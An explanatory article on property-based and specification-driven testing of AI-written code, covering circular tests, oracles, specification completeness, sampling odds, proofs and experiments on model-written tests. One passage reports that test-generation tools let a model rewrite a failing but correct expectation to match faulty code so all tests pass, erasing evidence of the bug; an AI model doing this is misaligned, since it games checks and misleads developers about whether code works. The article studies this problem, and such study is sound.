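# Property-based and specification-driven testing of AI-written software

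## How property-based tests work and why AI-written tests can be circular

In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that a program must obey for every valid input, and a tool runs the program on many generated inputs, looking for one that breaks the rule. Specification-driven testing is the broader practice of taking a program's expected behaviour from a specification (anything from a prose requirements document to a logical formula) instead of from the program itself. Both are older than AI coding tools, but they have gained a new use because large language models now write both programs and their tests, often with little human review of either.

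Coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files until they determine that a task is complete, routinely write tests. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) examined 114,134 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Of the pull requests with traces of an agent, 60.1% changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the rest. Within a single project, and for changes of equal size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher with an agent. Agent-supported changes also added new tests more often and revised old ones less often. The source of these tests' expected results therefore matters for a great deal of ordinary code.

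### A misread request

Someone asks a model to remove duplicates from a list of integers. As Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out, the request has two readings. It can mean keeping one copy of each element, so that `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]` becomes `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. It can also mean dropping every element that occurs more than once, which gives `[1, 3, 4]`. Suppose the person wants the second, perhaps because the numbers are tickets and a ticket scanned twice is void. A typical model response follows the first reading:

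```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

The function builds a dictionary with the list's elements as its keys. Keys cannot repeat, so one copy of each element survives, in the original order. Now suppose the model goes on to write a test:

```python
def test_remove_duplicates():
    assert remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) == [1, 2, 3, 4]
```

The test passes with 100% line coverage of the function, but it cannot reveal the error because the expected list contains the same error.

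This test is circular, meaning its expected result comes from the code it checks or from the same misreading of the request that produced the code. The test would look the same whether the model worked out what `dict.fromkeys` returns and wrote that down, or ignored the code and misread the request a second time.

In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) call it "circularity of error" when a test generator takes the implementation as its standard of correctness. Such tests record what the code does, which may differ from what it should do. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) describe a subtler problem they call error propagation. Everything in a language model's context influences what it writes next, so faulty code there can bias the tests that follow. In their experiments, tests that a model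 wrote after faulty code exposed fewer faults than tests it wrote independently (14% against 25%).

Common tooling makes this worse. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) explains that test generators usually run each new test on the existing code, then repair or discard the ones that fail. Suppose the model's test had matched the ticket request and expected `[1, 3, 4]`. The test fails, the tool feeds the failure back, and the model changes the expectation to `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. Everything then passes, and the only evidence that the code is wrong has been removed.

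Charoosaei and colleagues call a test "fault-enforcing" if it passes on faulty code and fails on the corrected version. In one example, they planted a fault in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, by inverting a check for a missing optimizer. The model then wrote a test asserting that the function's default call raises an error. Anyone who later repairs the check will see that test fail and will have to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong. If the code is right, a circular test does no such harm and can guard against accidental changes later, but a passing result looks the same whether the code is right or wrong.

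Here is a check that separates the two readings of "remove duplicates". It uses Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, and adapts a condition that Lahiri gives for the function's output:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def values_occurring_once(numbers):
    return {n for n in numbers if numbers.count(n) == 1}

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_drops_repeated_elements(numbers):
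    result = remove_duplicates(numbers)
    assert set(result) == values_occurring_once(numbers)
```

The rule is that the output must contain exactly those values that occur once in the input. The model's function breaks this rule on any list with a repeated value. But a programmer could just as easily write a rule that the output must contain every value from the input exactly once, and the function would pass on every list the tool tried. If the model that misread the request also writes the property, the property-based test will probably be circular too, and running it on a hundred random lists instead of one will not expose the mistake.

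### The parts of a property-based test

The first test of `remove_duplicates` was example-based, meaning it checked one concrete input against one expected output. David MacIver, who created Hypothesis, argued in Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019) that such tests appear to show far more than they do. In his example, a test is named for the general claim that users can join a project up to its collaborator limit, but it only adds three particular users to a project with a limit of three. The property-based version freely varies the project's name and the list of users and sets the limit to match the length of the list, so it covers the general claim.

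A sorting function shows the parts more clearly. Quicksort picks one element of a list as a pivot, puts the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and sorts each side in the same way. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, use a version with a fault, which looks roughly like this with a test attached:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

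def quicksort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    pivot, rest = xs[0], xs[1:]
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in rest if x > pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_quicksort(xs):
    ys = quicksort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
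```

An element equal to the pivot is neither smaller nor larger, so it disappears. Given `[2, 1, 2]`, the function returns `[1, 2]`.

The *property* is the rule that must hold for every valid input: the output is in ascending order and is a permutation of the input, meaning the same elements with the same number of copies. The *generator* is `st.lists(st.integers())`, which draws lists of integers; Hypothesis uses the word "strategy" for it. The *oracle* is whatever decides if an observed output is acceptable, here the two `assert` lines. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, put the whole arrangement in one formula. For a program *f* with input space *X*, a precondition *pre* that marks the valid inputs, and a property *P*, the test approximates

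∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

by sampling, since *X* is usually far too large to go through. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs unless the user sets another number.

How much the test can find depends on the property. Naziri and colleagues show a quicksort test that checks only the order of the output, and they note that a quicksort which drops elements still passes it. So would a function that returned an empty list every time. A half-measure is easy to miss. The sample test on the front page of the Hypothesis documentation checks order and also compares the set of input values with the set of output values, but a set ignores repeats, so on lists of integers this check would accept the faulty quicksort as well. For the input `[2, 1, 2]` and the output `[1, 2]`, the options come out like this:

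| Check | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | Pass |
| Ascending order and equal sets | Pass |
| Ascending order and permutation (equal counts) | Fail |
| Equality with Python's built-in `sorted` | Fail |

For integers, the order and permutation properties together allow only one correct output for each input. The test in the last row instead compares the program with a second implementation that the tester already trusts, as the Hypothesis tutorial does for a selection sort. When such an implementation exists, this is often the easiest oracle to write.

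The generator needs as much care. If it drew only lists of distinct integers, the quicksort would pass every time, whatever the property. A generator can also be too broad. When the tutorial's author widened the lists to include floating-point numbers, the test failed on `[1.0, nan, 0]`, where `nan` is the special value "not a number". Sorting is not well defined for a list containing `nan`, so this was a false alarm, meaning a test failure on behaviour that the specification permits. The fix was to exclude `nan` from the generator.

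The third way to go wrong is harder to notice, because the tests pass but mostly use trivial inputs. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, tested the rule that inserting an element into an ordered list leaves the list ordered. They generated random lists and discarded the unordered ones. All 100 tests passed, but 81 of them used a list with at most one element. Every list that short is ordered, while only half of two-element lists are, so the filter removed most of the interesting cases. An insertion function that worked only on very short lists could have passed. They fixed this by writing a custom generator for ordered lists.

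When a test fails, the tool *shrinks* the input. If the first list to expose the quicksort fault is `[14, -3, 14, 208]`, Hypothesis tries simpler variants, with fewer elements or numbers closer to zero, and keeps a variant if the test still fails on it. It can end at `[0, 0]`. Removing either zero leaves a list that the function sorts correctly, so a reader can see that the repeated value triggers the fault. The Hypothesis README shows this counterexample for a sort with a similar fault. MacIver's article in Increment describes a less obvious case, from Python bindings to the Argon2 password-hashing library. Each parameter in the shrunk example was at its minimum except the hash length, which was 513. The underlying C code had a fixed buffer, and lengths above 512 broke it.

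Property-based testing began with QuickCheck, Claessen and Hughes's Haskell tool of about 300 lines, which lets programmers write properties as ordinary functions. One of their first examples was the law that reversing two joined lists gives the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first. They also tested a wrong version of the law, which left the two reversed parts in their original order, and QuickCheck produced a counterexample on the first test. The code was correct and the property was wrong, which can be the case whenever a property-based test fails. MacIver (2015) announced Hypothesis, a Python library he based on QuickCheck, in *Hypothesis 1.0 is out*.

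### The oracle problem

It is easy to generate a hundred inputs but harder to judge the outputs, because nobody has worked out the right answers in advance. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour on a given input. The term "test oracle" goes back to William Howden's work in 1978. Property-based testing does not remove the problem. Claessen and Hughes said explicitly that the human tester must supply a pass-or-fail criterion that a machine can check.

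Barr and colleagues classify test oracles by where their information comes from. It can come from a formal specification or from a related artefact, such as the documentation or an earlier version of the system. Some failures, such as crashes, can be recognised without a specification. When none of these is adequate, the last source is a person who knows what the software is for. In these terms, a test is circular when its oracle is derived from the program being tested or from the misunderstanding behind that program.

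Some properties can be tested without knowing the expected answers. A round-trip test, for example, converts data to another format and back, then checks that nothing has changed. MacIver reports in Increment that one such test found a bug in dateutil, a Python date library, which read `0005-01-01T00:00:05` back as `0001-05-01T00:00:05`, with the year and month swapped.

The duplicates example suggests that general rules of this sort are not enough to avoid circularity, even though they don't come from the code. Three plausible rules for `remove_duplicates` are that no value appears twice in the output, that every output value comes from the input, and that running the function a second time changes nothing. These rules would expose many coding slips, but all three are true under both readings of the request, so they would not expose the misreading. A property can expose a misunderstanding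 only if it covers the point that someone misunderstood. That information has to come from the intent, meaning what the person who asked for the software wants it to do, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

### Prose, properties and proofs

A prose requirement such as "remove duplicates" is easy to read and write, but a machine cannot run it. An executable property is a rule that a machine can run, and writing one forces a choice that the prose left open. For example, whoever wrote the ticket property had to decide whether to keep or remove a repeated number. Making this choice is useful even before any test runs, provided that the person making it knows what the user wants.

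The same rule can then be checked in three ways, which Lahiri distinguishes by how much they cover. Tests cover finitely many inputs, runtime checks cover each execution once the software is in use, and proofs cover all possible inputs. Runtime checks slow the program down and detect an error only when it happens. Proofs need a richer specification and special tools, such as Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

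A proof is the strongest of these, but it proves only the stated rule. One could prove that the model's `remove_duplicates` keeps exactly one copy of every element for every list, and the void tickets would still be in the output. Going from tests to proofs extends the guarantee to more inputs but doesn't bring the rule closer to what the user intended. Lahiri therefore treats validating specifications as the central bottleneck, since only the user can say whether a specification is right. When the specification is right, how much a check can guarantee depends on its soundness and completeness, roughly whether it accepts every correct program and rejects every incorrect one.

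Properties may help even when no human writes them. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) describes a "cycle of self-deception" in which a model repeats its own biases when it tries to correct its own code. The paper argues that checking high-level rules breaks the cycle, because verifying a solution is often much easier than producing one. It measured 87.0% accuracy for verification and 63.0% for code generation.

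Those figures don't show how often a model gets both the code and the check wrong on the same task. Suppose they refer to the same set of tasks, with wrong code on 37% and wrong checks on 13%. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, both would occur on about 5% of the tasks. If every wrong check fell on a task where the code was also wrong, both would occur on 13%, and more than a third of the faulty programs would be tested by a faulty check. A model can therefore be better at checking than at coding and still get both wrong on the same requests. The open question is whether taking the expected behaviour from outside the code makes a test independent of the code's mistakes, or whether the misreading of the request that led to the wrong code also leads to a wrong test.

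## What a specification-derived check can establish in principle

A test can take its property from a specification, pass on every input it tries, and still leave a wrong program in place. The formula that Naziri and colleagues use for a property-based test helps to show how:

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

The chosen precondition *pre* and property *P* may differ from what the user wanted, which is the gap between intent and specification. The code that tests the actual program against that rule may check less than the rule requires, or something slightly different, which is the gap between specification and check. There is also a sampling gap, because the formula covers every valid x but the tool tries perhaps a hundred of them. Running the test for longer narrows the sampling gap but doesn't fix a wrong rule or a faulty check.

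### Choosing the rule

Lahiri judges a specification by its soundness (whether it accepts every correct implementation) and its completeness (whether it rejects every incorrect one). Nobody can list all the implementations of either kind, so Lahiri approximates both measures with tests, each of which pairs an input with an output that the user would accept. A specification is sound with respect to those tests if it holds for every pair. To measure completeness, one alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects:

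completeness = altered outputs rejected ÷ altered outputs tried

Completeness is a share because some altered outputs may be correct too, for instance when a function may return its elements in any order. Neither measurement needs an implementation, so a team can make both before anyone writes the program. (Readers of the older literature should know that Barr and colleagues use the words the other way round. Their "sound" oracle accepts only correct behaviour, and their "complete" oracle accepts all correct behaviour.)

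Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tried these measures on a set of Dafny specifications, with up to five altered outputs per test. One task asked for the elements that two arrays have in common. GPT-4's specification had two conditions, which would look like this in Python:

```python
assert all(x in a and x in b for x in result)
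assert len(set(result)) == len(result)
```

One specification for finding the elements shared by two arrays requires that every element of the result appear in both arrays and that no element repeat. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but its completeness score was only 0.6. For the arrays `[3, 4, 5, 6]` and `[5, 7, 4, 10]`, it accepts the right answer, `[4, 5]`, but also accepts `[4]` or `[5]` alone. An empty list satisfies it for any two arrays, because it has no elements that could break either condition. So a function that always returned an empty list would pass a property-based test of this specification on every input, and one could even prove that the function meets it.

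The trouble is that the first condition is a one-way implication: if x is in the result, then x is in both arrays. The repair is to make it two-way:

∀x: x ∈ result ⇔ (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)

With the ban on repeats kept in both versions, the verdicts for the same two arrays are these:

| Output | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|
| `[4, 5]` | Accept | Accept |
| `[5, 4]` | Accept | Accept |
| `[4]` | Accept | Reject |
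| `[]` | Accept | Reject |
| `[6]` | Reject | Reject |

Another specification in the set covered a function that finds the largest difference between any two elements of a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every such difference, so a function that returned an enormous number would have satisfied it. Weak rules like these seem to be the usual problem. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies and found that 38 reported weak or missing assertions, while 11 reported assertions strict enough to reject correct behaviour. They caution that how often studies report a failure may not match how often it happens. If anything, weak assertions probably go unreported more often, because over-strict ones make tests fail and so get noticed.

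Both of Lahiri's measures rely on the tests being right. In the Dafny set, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a specification that reviewers had labelled strong failed the soundness check. For the set's "remove duplicates" task, GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each value, contrary to the tests, and correctly failed the soundness check. The check caught this misreading because the tests came with the benchmark, whose creators had already decided what the task meant. If GPT-4 had also written the tests from the same misreading, its specification could have scored perfectly on both measures. The measures replace a question about a formula with questions about a few concrete examples, which a user can answer more easily.

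### Turning the rule into a check

A correct rule can still be hard to test. Barr and colleagues point out that specifications are usually abstract while programs produce concrete output, so someone has to work out when the two agree. Sometimes the program doesn't show the relevant behaviour at all. Naziri and colleagues describe a test of cronie, a Unix job scheduler. Its manual defines which lines of a configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but the program never reports how it has read a line. Because cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, a coding agent wrote a test that creates 1,000 of them and then adds the line in question. An error means that cronie has read the line as a setting. The check works, but it relies on a limit unrelated to the rule being tested.

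A check can also cover less than its specification. In the same study, a test of the PostgreSQL database discards any query that the server rejects, so a server that wrongly rejected valid queries would pass. The weakness is in the test code, so a person who reviewed only the specification would not find it.

False alarms can start in the test code too. In the tutorial *How to Specify It!*, Hughes (2020), one of QuickCheck's two authors, plants a fault in a binary search tree, which keeps its keys in order. The faulty `insert` adds a second entry when a key is already present. The test of `insert` fails, as it should, but so do the tests of `delete` and `union`, which are correct. These tests fail because the generator builds its random trees by calling `insert`, so the other functions receive invalid trees. Hughes adds a separate test to check that every generated tree is valid. Even when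 a test takes its property from the specification, its inputs may still come from the code.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a study of model-written programs, suggests that this gap can be large. It reports that deriving the oracles from natural-language specifications improved fault detection, but the corrected test suites still detected at most about 30% of the faults, even with an explicit description of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults. Because the suites already had those inputs, adding more could hardly have helped.

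### Trying some of the inputs

Suppose that a fault breaks the property on a share *p* of the inputs that the generator draws, and that the draws are independent. Each draw misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of finding it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of inputs that trigger the fault | Found with 100 inputs | Found with 1,000 inputs | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
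|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | about 30,000 |

Hypothesis runs a hundred inputs by default, which is enough for common faults but too few for rare ones. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues use the same formula in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* to argue that sampling can never replace proof, though they note that deliberately chosen tests are not random samples.

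*p* depends on the generator as well as on the fault. If the generator produces only distinct numbers, *p* is zero for the quicksort that loses repeated elements. Useful tests can be hard to generate for programs with complicated inputs. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) gives the example of compilers, whose valid inputs might be well-typed programs. These are extremely rare among all possible inputs, so a generator that draws inputs at random and discards the invalid ones will discard nearly everything it draws.

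Many faults also appear only when two inputs are related. Hughes tests that after inserting one key into a tree, looking up a second key gives the right answer. The interesting case is when the keys are equal, but two keys drawn independently are equal only about 3.3% of the time. A fault that needed two such coincidences at once would have a *p* of about 0.1%, and 100 tests would find it about one time in ten. Bigger inputs don't necessarily help. *Etna* (2026), a paper on a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, reports that larger trees could be worse at exposing faults when the property depended on a relation between its inputs.

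Some tools deliberately don't draw inputs independently. A coverage-guided fuzzer, for example, keeps inputs that reach new parts of the program and alters them to make the next ones. The formula doesn't apply to such a tool, which may do much better than independent draws or get stuck near the inputs it already has. Another approach is to adjust the generator's weights, the probabilities of its individual random choices, which are difficult to set by hand. Tjoa and Garg (2025), in *Tuning Random Generators*, tuned them automatically for valid and varied inputs and found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster.

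For some tests, no generator can produce all the valid inputs and only those, however it is tuned. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing*, treat a generator as a program that turns random bits into test inputs, and ask which sets of inputs such a program can cover. One of their examples is a tool that warns about C programs that may run forever. Testing it requires programs that do run forever, paired with the inputs on which they do so. Yu and colleagues show that no generator can produce every such pair without also producing pairs in which the program stops.

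Their other main example is a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. An efficient generator can cover all the satisfiable formulas by picking an assignment first and then building a formula that it satisfies. No efficient generator can cover all the unsatisfiable formulas unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Testers can still generate many useful unsatisfiable formulas, but an efficient generator will always miss some, and a fault that only those formulas trigger has a *p* of zero.

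### What a pass is worth

Everyone hopes that a passing test means the code is right. How far it does depends on how often wrong code would have passed as well. Let *q* be the share of programs that are correct before any testing, *a* the probability that a correct program passes, and *b* the probability that a wrong one does. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(correct | pass) = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the result is *q*, so the pass provides no information. A pass is evidence that the program is correct only if correct code is more likely to pass than wrong code. *CVeDRL* (2026), a paper on training models to verify code, applies the theorem to generated tests in this way and accounts for tests whose own assertions are wrong.

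In an invented example, 60 of 100 programs are correct and 40 are wrong. An independent test and a circular test each pass 95% of the correct programs. The independent test passes 40% of the wrong ones, while the circular test, which usually repeats the program's mistake, passes 90%.

| | Independent test | Circular test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass | 57 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 16 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
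| Chance that a passing program is correct | 78% | 61% |
| Chance that a failing program is correct | 11% | 43% |

Passing the independent test raises the chance that a program is correct from 60% to 78%, while passing the circular test raises it by only one percentage point. Failing the circular test is also weak evidence that a program is incorrect, because nearly half of the programs that fail it are correct.

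Real differences can be smaller than this. Konstantinou and colleagues found that independent tests detected only 25% of faults, compared with 14% for tests written after faulty code. If each fault stood for one wrong program and correct programs always passed, the share of passing programs that are correct would rise from 60% to 67% with independent tests and to 64% with the others.

*BACE* (2026), which describes a system that generates code and tests together, goes further and assigns a separate probability to each way a pass can mislead. Correct code can pass a broken test, wrong code can pass a valid test, and wrong code can pass a broken test, which *BACE* calls a "coincidental pass". That name fits when the errors are unrelated, but not when the same misreading produced both the code and the test.

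The same arithmetic shows why more inputs cannot make up for a shared misreading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of the 40 wrong programs contain coding slips and the other 10 do exactly what a misread request asked for. A property based on that misreading exposes 27 of the 30 programs with slips and none of the other 10, and raises no false alarms. Of the 73 programs that pass, 60 are correct, or 82%. If the tool runs a million inputs per program and exposes all 30 slips, the figure rises to 60 out of 70, or 86%, and running it longer cannot raise it further because the 10 programs that share the misreading still pass.

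### What the oracle compares the program with

To lower *b*, the oracle has to compare the program with something that doesn't share its mistakes. Mughal and Bilal call this the oracle's source of authority, meaning what one would cite to justify its verdict. They distinguish it from the oracle's form because two identical assertions can have different sources, such as when one encodes a written requirement and the other a model's guess. Of the 83 studies in their review, 35 used oracles derived mainly from a specification, 17 relied on the code or its existing tests, and 17 relied on the model's own knowledge.

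The main types of oracle used in property-based testing each need a different outside standard:

| Type | What it compares | Outside standard |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | One output with a stated condition | The written rule |
| Round trip | The original input with the result of an operation and its inverse | The requirement that the two operations cancel out |
| Differential | The program's output with another implementation's | The other implementation |
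| Metamorphic | The outputs of two related runs | A known relation between the right answers |
| Model-based | The program's behaviour with that of a simplified model | The description from which someone wrote the model |

Contracts are the most common type of oracle. Naziri and colleagues classified a sample of 500 property-based tests that a coding agent had written for ten large programs, and estimated that contracts were the main oracle in 54% of the agent's tests. Metamorphic oracles made up 21%, differential oracles 19% and round trips about 4%. The easiest way to state the right output in a contract is often to compute it, which means writing the function a second time. Hughes warns against this because any misconception in the implementation is likely to reappear in the copy. He suggests constructing a case with an obvious answer instead, such as inserting a key into a tree and then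 looking it up.

Round trips and metamorphic relations don't require anyone to know the right output, but badly wrong programs can satisfy them. Reversing a list twice should give back the original list. As Hughes notes, a `reverse` function that returns its input unchanged always passes this test, though a single example would expose it. Barr and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with the rule that eᵃ multiplied by e⁻ᵃ must equal 1. A program that computed powers of 2 instead of e would satisfy that relation, and so would one that always returned 1.

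The strength of a differential oracle is limited by how independent the second implementation is. Mughal and Bilal rank comparison with a separately developed program above comparison among existing programs, and rank agreement among several programs written by the same model last. This ranking is a conceptual claim that they have not tested. They also accept that a well-tested reference implementation can be a better guide than a defective specification. Still, comparing closely related code can be informative. One PostgreSQL test in Naziri and colleagues' study compares two functions of the same server that should agree on the value in a given row, and found a case where one returned a value and the other returned nothing.

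In the cronie tests, for example, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model that works out when a job should run according to the manual, then compared the results with cronie's own list. Naziri and colleagues count this as a contract because the test itself computes the expected output. For a job set to run on every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday. The manual was the outside standard, so the model was useful only if the agent had read the manual correctly.

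The choices of oracle and inputs affect each other, as Mughal and Bilal's running example of leap years can show. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. A function that checks only for divisibility by 4 satisfies both the contract that every leap year is divisible by 4 and the metamorphic relation that years 400 apart get the same answer. A differential test against a correct calendar library can expose the error, but only on century years not divisible by 400, such as 1900, which make up 0.75% of all years. A uniform random sample of 100 years has about a 53% chance of including one. A tester who knows the century rule would generate more century years, so the specification helps choose inputs as well as judge outputs.

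### What a proof adds

A proof shows that a program satisfies a property on every input, not only the inputs tested. A proof checker such as Lean verifies reasoning that covers all inputs, so nobody has to run the program on each one. This works even for properties that no algorithm can decide in general, such as whether a program eventually stops, because a person or model supplies an argument for one particular program and the checker only has to confirm that each step is valid.

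Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on six real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from issues in Python projects. The projects' own tests had accepted the faulty code in all six cases. For each bug, the researchers wrote a Lean specification based on the issue report, proved that the repaired code satisfied it, and used a counterexample to prove that the faulty code did not. The specifications had a median length of 28 lines.

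One bug was in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A function was supposed to produce derangements, which are rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place. Its filter compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself, so for the list `[1, 0]` it accepted `[1, 0]`, in which nothing has moved. The specification requires every candidate the filter accepts to differ from the original list at every position. This is enough to tell the faulty filter from the repaired one. However, a filter that rejected every candidate would also satisfy the specification, just as an empty list satisfied GPT-4's rule about common elements. Amrollahi and colleagues deliberately made it one-way, to target the one requirement that the bug violated.

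The counterexamples are very small. They include the two-element list, a regression with a single feature, and the equation x⁴ + y² = c. A property-based test with the same rule and a sensible generator would probably have found most of these bugs within a hundred inputs. But the projects didn't have the rule, and Amrollahi and colleagues wrote theirs after the bugs were known. They also chose the six cases from about twenty attempts because these were clearer to present. The cases show that a short specification can distinguish faulty code from repaired code, but not that anyone would have thought to write it in advance.

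Proof has a clearer advantage when the triggering inputs are rare or enormous. Amrollahi and colleagues mention the binary search in Java's standard library, which for nearly a decade computed a midpoint by adding two positions and halving the sum. On very large arrays, the sum was too big for Java's integers and overflowed. A proof would have exposed this if it modelled integers as Java stores them. With ordinary mathematical integers, the calculation is correct and the proof would have succeeded.

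Even a proof can therefore leave a gap between specification and check, because it applies to a mathematical model that may differ from the real program. The SWE-bench proofs have this gap too, since they concern Lean versions of Python code. In one of them, the Lean version of a faulty function returns a single row of numbers, while the Python code returned two identical rows. The difference doesn't matter for that bug, but somebody had to make that judgment. Verification also tends to cover only part of a system. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely developers state what they want, notes that verified components still have to work with unverified databases, parsers and caches. It adds that a complete formal specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application.

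Proving that a program meets its specification does not narrow the gap between the specification and what was intended. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this and warn in particular about vacuous specifications, which any implementation satisfies. Proofs can also be hard to obtain. In their experiment on Verina, a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 29 of its own programs correct. Another 113 passed their tests, but neither a proof nor a counterexample was found for them. Stronger models will probably prove more.

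### Defects outside any specification

Some defects escape even when all three gaps are small, because no specification covers them. Zietsman (2026) sorts these defects into five categories. The scheme is one author's proposal, and nobody has yet tested it against a collection of real defects, but it is a useful starting point.

Two of the categories contain defects that a specification could have caught. Either nobody wrote the relevant rule, as with a forgotten boundary case, or covering every combination of inputs would have taken more effort than it was worth. Property-based testing reduces that effort because one rule can cover many combinations.

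Zietsman's next category is behaviour that depends on the running system, such as a race condition, where the result changes with the timing of two operations. He considers such defects impossible to specify before the program runs. Amrollahi and colleagues implicitly disagree, since they list a race condition among the bugs that a specification catches and ordinary tests miss. Their view seems closer to the truth, because a team can easily write down in advance that two simultaneous updates must both survive. The difficulty is mostly in checking that rule, which requires producing the timing that breaks it. Performance on particular hardware is a better example of something a team may learn only from the running system.

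A program can behave correctly and still have structural defects. For example, a module might depend on another that it was supposed to leave alone, or a team might abandon a redesign halfway through. Tests of inputs and outputs won't reveal these defects. A tool can enforce a written rule about which modules may depend on each other, but many design decisions exist only in the memory of the people who made them.

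In the remaining category, the specification itself is wrong because it does not match the intent. Zietsman proposes testing the software with its users and watching how they use it.

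## Experiments that show the tester faulty code

Researchers measure how much worse a tester does when it sees faulty code by having a language model test the same program with different information in its prompt, then counting the faults that each set of tests exposes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of this kind, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, on 11 models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3. Some prompts contained only the description of a programming task, while others contained correct or incorrect code, with or without the description.

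With the description and correct code, 73.9% of the models' tests were right, meaning that a correct program passed them, and the tests exposed 47.4% of the faulty programs. With the description and incorrect code, only 47.1% of the tests were right, and they exposed 38.1% of the faulty programs. Removing the description from the incorrect code left accuracy almost unchanged, at 47.0%, but lowered the share of faulty programs exposed to 23%.

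On 41 bugs from real Python projects, the models exposed 13.5% when the prompt contained the corrected code and 7.1% when it contained the buggy code. Both rates overstate the models' ability, because these 41 were the only bugs from an initial 993 for which the models wrote any correct tests.

In their results, replacing correct code with incorrect code lowered test accuracy by 17.1 percentage points when the code came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written it. This fits poorly with the idea that a model's own mistakes mislead it most. Individual models varied so much that the evidence is weak, but it suggests that incorrect code makes a model's tests less accurate no matter who wrote the code.

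### Tests written after the code

Someone testing a faulty program doesn't have a correct version to put in the prompt, so the practical choice is whether to show the tester the code at all. Konstantinou and colleagues tested this directly. They asked five models for ten solutions to each task in three benchmarks of Python problems, which range from introductory exercises to tasks that use outside libraries. They kept solutions that ran but gave a wrong answer on at least one, and no more than half, of the benchmark's tests. If several were left for one task, they used the one that failed the fewest. This selection leaves out crashes and obvious mistakes, so the detection rates are probably lower than they would be for all the faults these models make.

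In one condition, the conversation began with a request for code, followed by the faulty program as the model's answer and then a request for tests. In the other, the model received only the task description, in a new conversation. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference implementation. The tool could repair tests that did not compile, but it left failing tests unchanged.

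This comparison produced the detection rates cited earlier, about 14% for tests that followed the code and 25% for tests written from the description alone. The Bayes calculation in the previous section showed that a pass is only modest evidence of correctness at either rate.

Konstantinou and colleagues also put the faulty code into a fresh prompt, with and without techniques that are supposed to make models more careful. The table gives the percentage points of detection that each model lost, compared with testing from the description alone:

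| Model | Same conversation as the code | Description and code | Summary of the code first | Chain of thought | Chain of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.8 | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.7 | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.6 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 |

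In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons about the expected behaviour before it writes the tests. This made almost no difference for most models, and GPT-4.1 mini did worse with it. Chain of verification, in which the model questions its own draft tests, did not help either. For every model, summarising the code first gave worse results than showing the code itself, perhaps because a summary of faulty code can present the fault as a feature.

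The description helped little once the code was visible. Tests written from both detected 1.9 points more faults than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. On one of the benchmarks, tests written from deliberately vague descriptions without the code still beat tests written from the full description with the code by 10.6 to 14.0 points.

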